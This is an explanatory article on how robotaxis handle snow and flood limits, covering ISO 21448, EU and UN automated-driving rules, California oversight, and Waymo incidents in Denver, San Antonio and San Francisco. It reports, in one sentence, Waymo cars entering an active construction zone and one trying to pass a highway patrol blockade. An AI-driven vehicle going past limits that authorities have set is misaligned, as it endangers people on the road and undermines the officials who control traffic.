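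Weather can also change faster than a car can reach a safe place to stop. If freeway exits are 5 km apart, a car travelling at 72 km/h may need more than four minutes to reach the next one, and a snow squall or fog bank can cut visibility in seconds. The car therefore has to leave the freeway while visibility is still good, based on a forecast or a report from a car farther ahead.

A limit on falling snow leaves out much of the danger. Snow may fall for a few hours and then lie on the ground for weeks, and the white road can still mislead a classifier after the snow stops falling. Excluding snow-covered roads too would avoid those errors, but it could shut down a service in Minneapolis for much of the winter.

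ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a detector can miss a bus in snow while the camera, computer and software all work as built. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. Restricting when the system may operate is one way to deal with a known hazard, but it can't reliably protect against an unknown one because nobody knows which restriction to set. A company that doesn't know its detector has trouble with half-buried stop signs won't exclude the streets that have them.

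### European and UN rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows authorities to approve a fully automated vehicle only if it can recognise its own limits. Article 2(16) defines the ODD of an automated driving system (ADS) as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", including environmental restrictions.

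Annex II requires the system to recognise the conditions of its ODD, including rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings. It must detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate leaving the ODD. At the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and alert the operator, if there is one. The list isn't exhaustive and doesn't name snow lying on the road, but a car that needs visible lane markings would have to react when snow covered them.

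Under the annex, the car should also aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It may leave only after its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. An operator can have the car move from a bad spot to a better one nearby at up to 6 km/h. On packed snow, a car can't brake harder than about 2 m/s², so its braking distance is twice what it would be at 4 m/s².

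Under Annex II, manufacturers in Europe set the ODD, as they do in the United States, and could exclude snow. The regulation gives "no snow" as its example of an environmental restriction in the operating manual. The difference is that a European authority checks whether the system can recognise the limits its manufacturer has chosen. TNW therefore overstates the contrast a little when it describes the weather limits as "a licensed parameter" in Europe and as the company's decision in the United States.

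These requirements stayed the same in 2026. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the earlier regulation, mainly to prepare for unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking. Other fully automated vehicles are still capped at 1,500 registrations per type per year. Under the new parking rules, a car that only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief location error, may continue as soon as the system confirms that it is inside. Robotaxis have no such allowance for false alarms, such as briefly mistaking spray from a truck for a blizzard.

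The UN's regulation on automated driving systems is not yet in force. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

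The UN forum also worked on a parallel global technical regulation. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that manufacturers would have to describe the ODD, including weather and lighting, and monitor their systems after deployment.

That monitoring may miss some of the harm from stopping. UN drafting papers use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a car reaches when it gives up driving. *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE's proposal on the accompanying guidance, notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach this condition but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define. A robotaxi that halted in the only ploughed lane of a street could therefore count as a success.

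### American rules

No US federal agency approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. NHTSA can investigate a defect and press for a recall, but its guidance on these systems is voluntary. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that catalogues vehicle regulations, the agency began updating that guidance on 31 July 2026 and plans to release drafts topic by topic. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) also asked for public comments on the UN text, which would not bind American companies unless the agency turned it into a US rule.

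States have more direct control. The rules California adopted in 2018 required companies that wanted to deploy driverless cars to state their ODD and identify conditions, such as snow, fog and black ice, in which the cars could not operate reliably. The state can also narrow a company's ODD. According to ABC News, it temporarily barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after three of its cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade. Waymo said nobody was hurt. In Minnesota, by contrast, driverless cars were still in a legal grey area in January, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune.

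### Denver, Detroit and Toronto

Waymo opened driverless rides in Denver in September 2026. TNW calls it the company's first commercial service in a city with real snowfall. Denver gets about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, or 47 inches by the long-term average at its airport. Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service, gets less than five inches. Denver had almost no snow while Waymo was testing there the previous winter, so the cars may encounter their first serious Denver snowstorms while carrying passengers.

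Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow when it opened the service. It had said more about Minneapolis in January, when Robert Chen, its product lead for weather, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the company looked forward to serving Minnesotans year-round in the future. Waymo also acknowledged that in some weather every driver should stay off the road, and said it would follow local guidance.

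Following local guidance is a sensible minimum, but officials write it for human drivers. A detector may miss buses in snow that most people in Denver would consider ordinary. A company therefore needs its own limits, based on the conditions in which its system starts to fail. If Waymo published its limits, riders could plan around them, and outsiders could tell whether a stopped car had correctly declined to drive or had broken down.

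Robotaxis are expanding into more snowy cities. Waymo and Tesla both had cars on the streets of Detroit in November, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). The two fleets will face the same storms, Waymo's with lidar and radar and Tesla's with cameras alone. To compare them fairly, researchers would need each fleet's miles, crashes and weather stops in snow, because a company could keep its crash count low by parking its cars more often.

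Waymo is also planning a service in Toronto. Experts consider snow a solvable problem there but expect it to take more training data and time, according to Hughes (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* A strict weather limit would let the company open before it solves the problem, but the service would shut down when it snows.

### Floods in San Antonio and San Francisco

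Floods have tested Waymo's weather limits more publicly than snow has. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. The water swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Navarro and Clayton's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. SFist's *Glitch allows Waymos to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that other Waymos had stalled on flooded streets in Austin.

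Waymo filed a recall ten days later, covering 3,791 cars. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car that detected a possibly impassable flood on a faster road "may slow but not stop". Perception had worked, so a better flood detector would not have prevented this. The car failed between the fourth and fifth steps, because the software slowed it instead of stopping it.

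The first step might have kept the car parked if it had included a rule against driving under flash flood warnings. Two such warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. TNW (2026) reported that Waymo was still developing the full software fix in May. A developer can likewise restrict the ODD for heavy snow while it works on the software.

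Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the street's few passable lanes. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams. Stopping was safer for the Oak Street car than driving into the water, but it made the street harder for everyone else to use.

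Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. on Nov. 18, 2026. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a registry of AI incidents. That evidently wasn't enough, since a single car in the wrong lane can hold up traffic on a whole street.

Five days later, the company paused its Bay Area service before the storm, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of public safety advisories and forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. San Francisco's mayor gave no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The early pause kept empty cars out of flooded streets, but it also cancelled rides while the roads were still dry.

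### What declining costs

A human driver who decides the snow is too heavy can usually drive home slowly or pull into a petrol station. A driverless car may have nowhere to pull over, since snowbanks often fill the parking lane and the shoulder. If it stops in a traffic lane, it can hold up ambulances and the snowplow that would have cleared the street, and in a whiteout other drivers may not see it in time to avoid it.

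Stops also tend to happen together, because a storm pushes every car in the area past the same limit at about the same time. If 500 cars are on the road and 2% can't reach a parking place, ten will be blocking streets at once, while recovery crews are driving through the same snow. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had a similar effect. Waymos blocked traffic as they had trouble at junctions where the signals were out, and the company temporarily suspended its service, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune.

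Pausing before the storm avoids stranded cars but leaves riders without a service. Whether it makes them safer depends on what they do instead. Let r be the robotaxi's crash rate in the storm divided by a human driver's, and let s be the share of cancelled trips that people make anyway in a car with a human driver. If the other riders stay at home, pausing the service prevents crashes when

r > s

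and causes them when r is smaller. Suppose that half of the riders find another car. The pause then reduces crashes unless the robotaxi crashes less than half as often as a human driver would in the same storm.

On 23 November, the city was asking people to avoid nonessential travel, so s was probably low and the pause easy to justify. On an ordinary snowy workday in Minneapolis, most people still have to get to work. If 80% of them would otherwise drive or call another taxi, a robotaxi with 70% of the human crash rate would prevent crashes if it kept driving. The formula leaves out the severity of the crashes and the harm from blocked streets, but it shows why a company should not pause as soon as it starts snowing.

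Without a reliable estimate of r for heavy snow, strict limits make sense at first. If a car's performance in a blizzard is unknown, it should stay parked. The company should rely mainly on forecasts, with mid-trip stops as a backup for unpredicted weather. It can then relax the limits gradually, for example by allowing light snow on slow streets before heavy snow on freeways.

Strict limits also slow the collection of the evidence needed to relax them. Test cars with trained drivers can gather some of that evidence. Their crash record is a poor guide to how a driverless car would perform, but engineers can still compare the detector's output with what was on the road and count the buses it missed.
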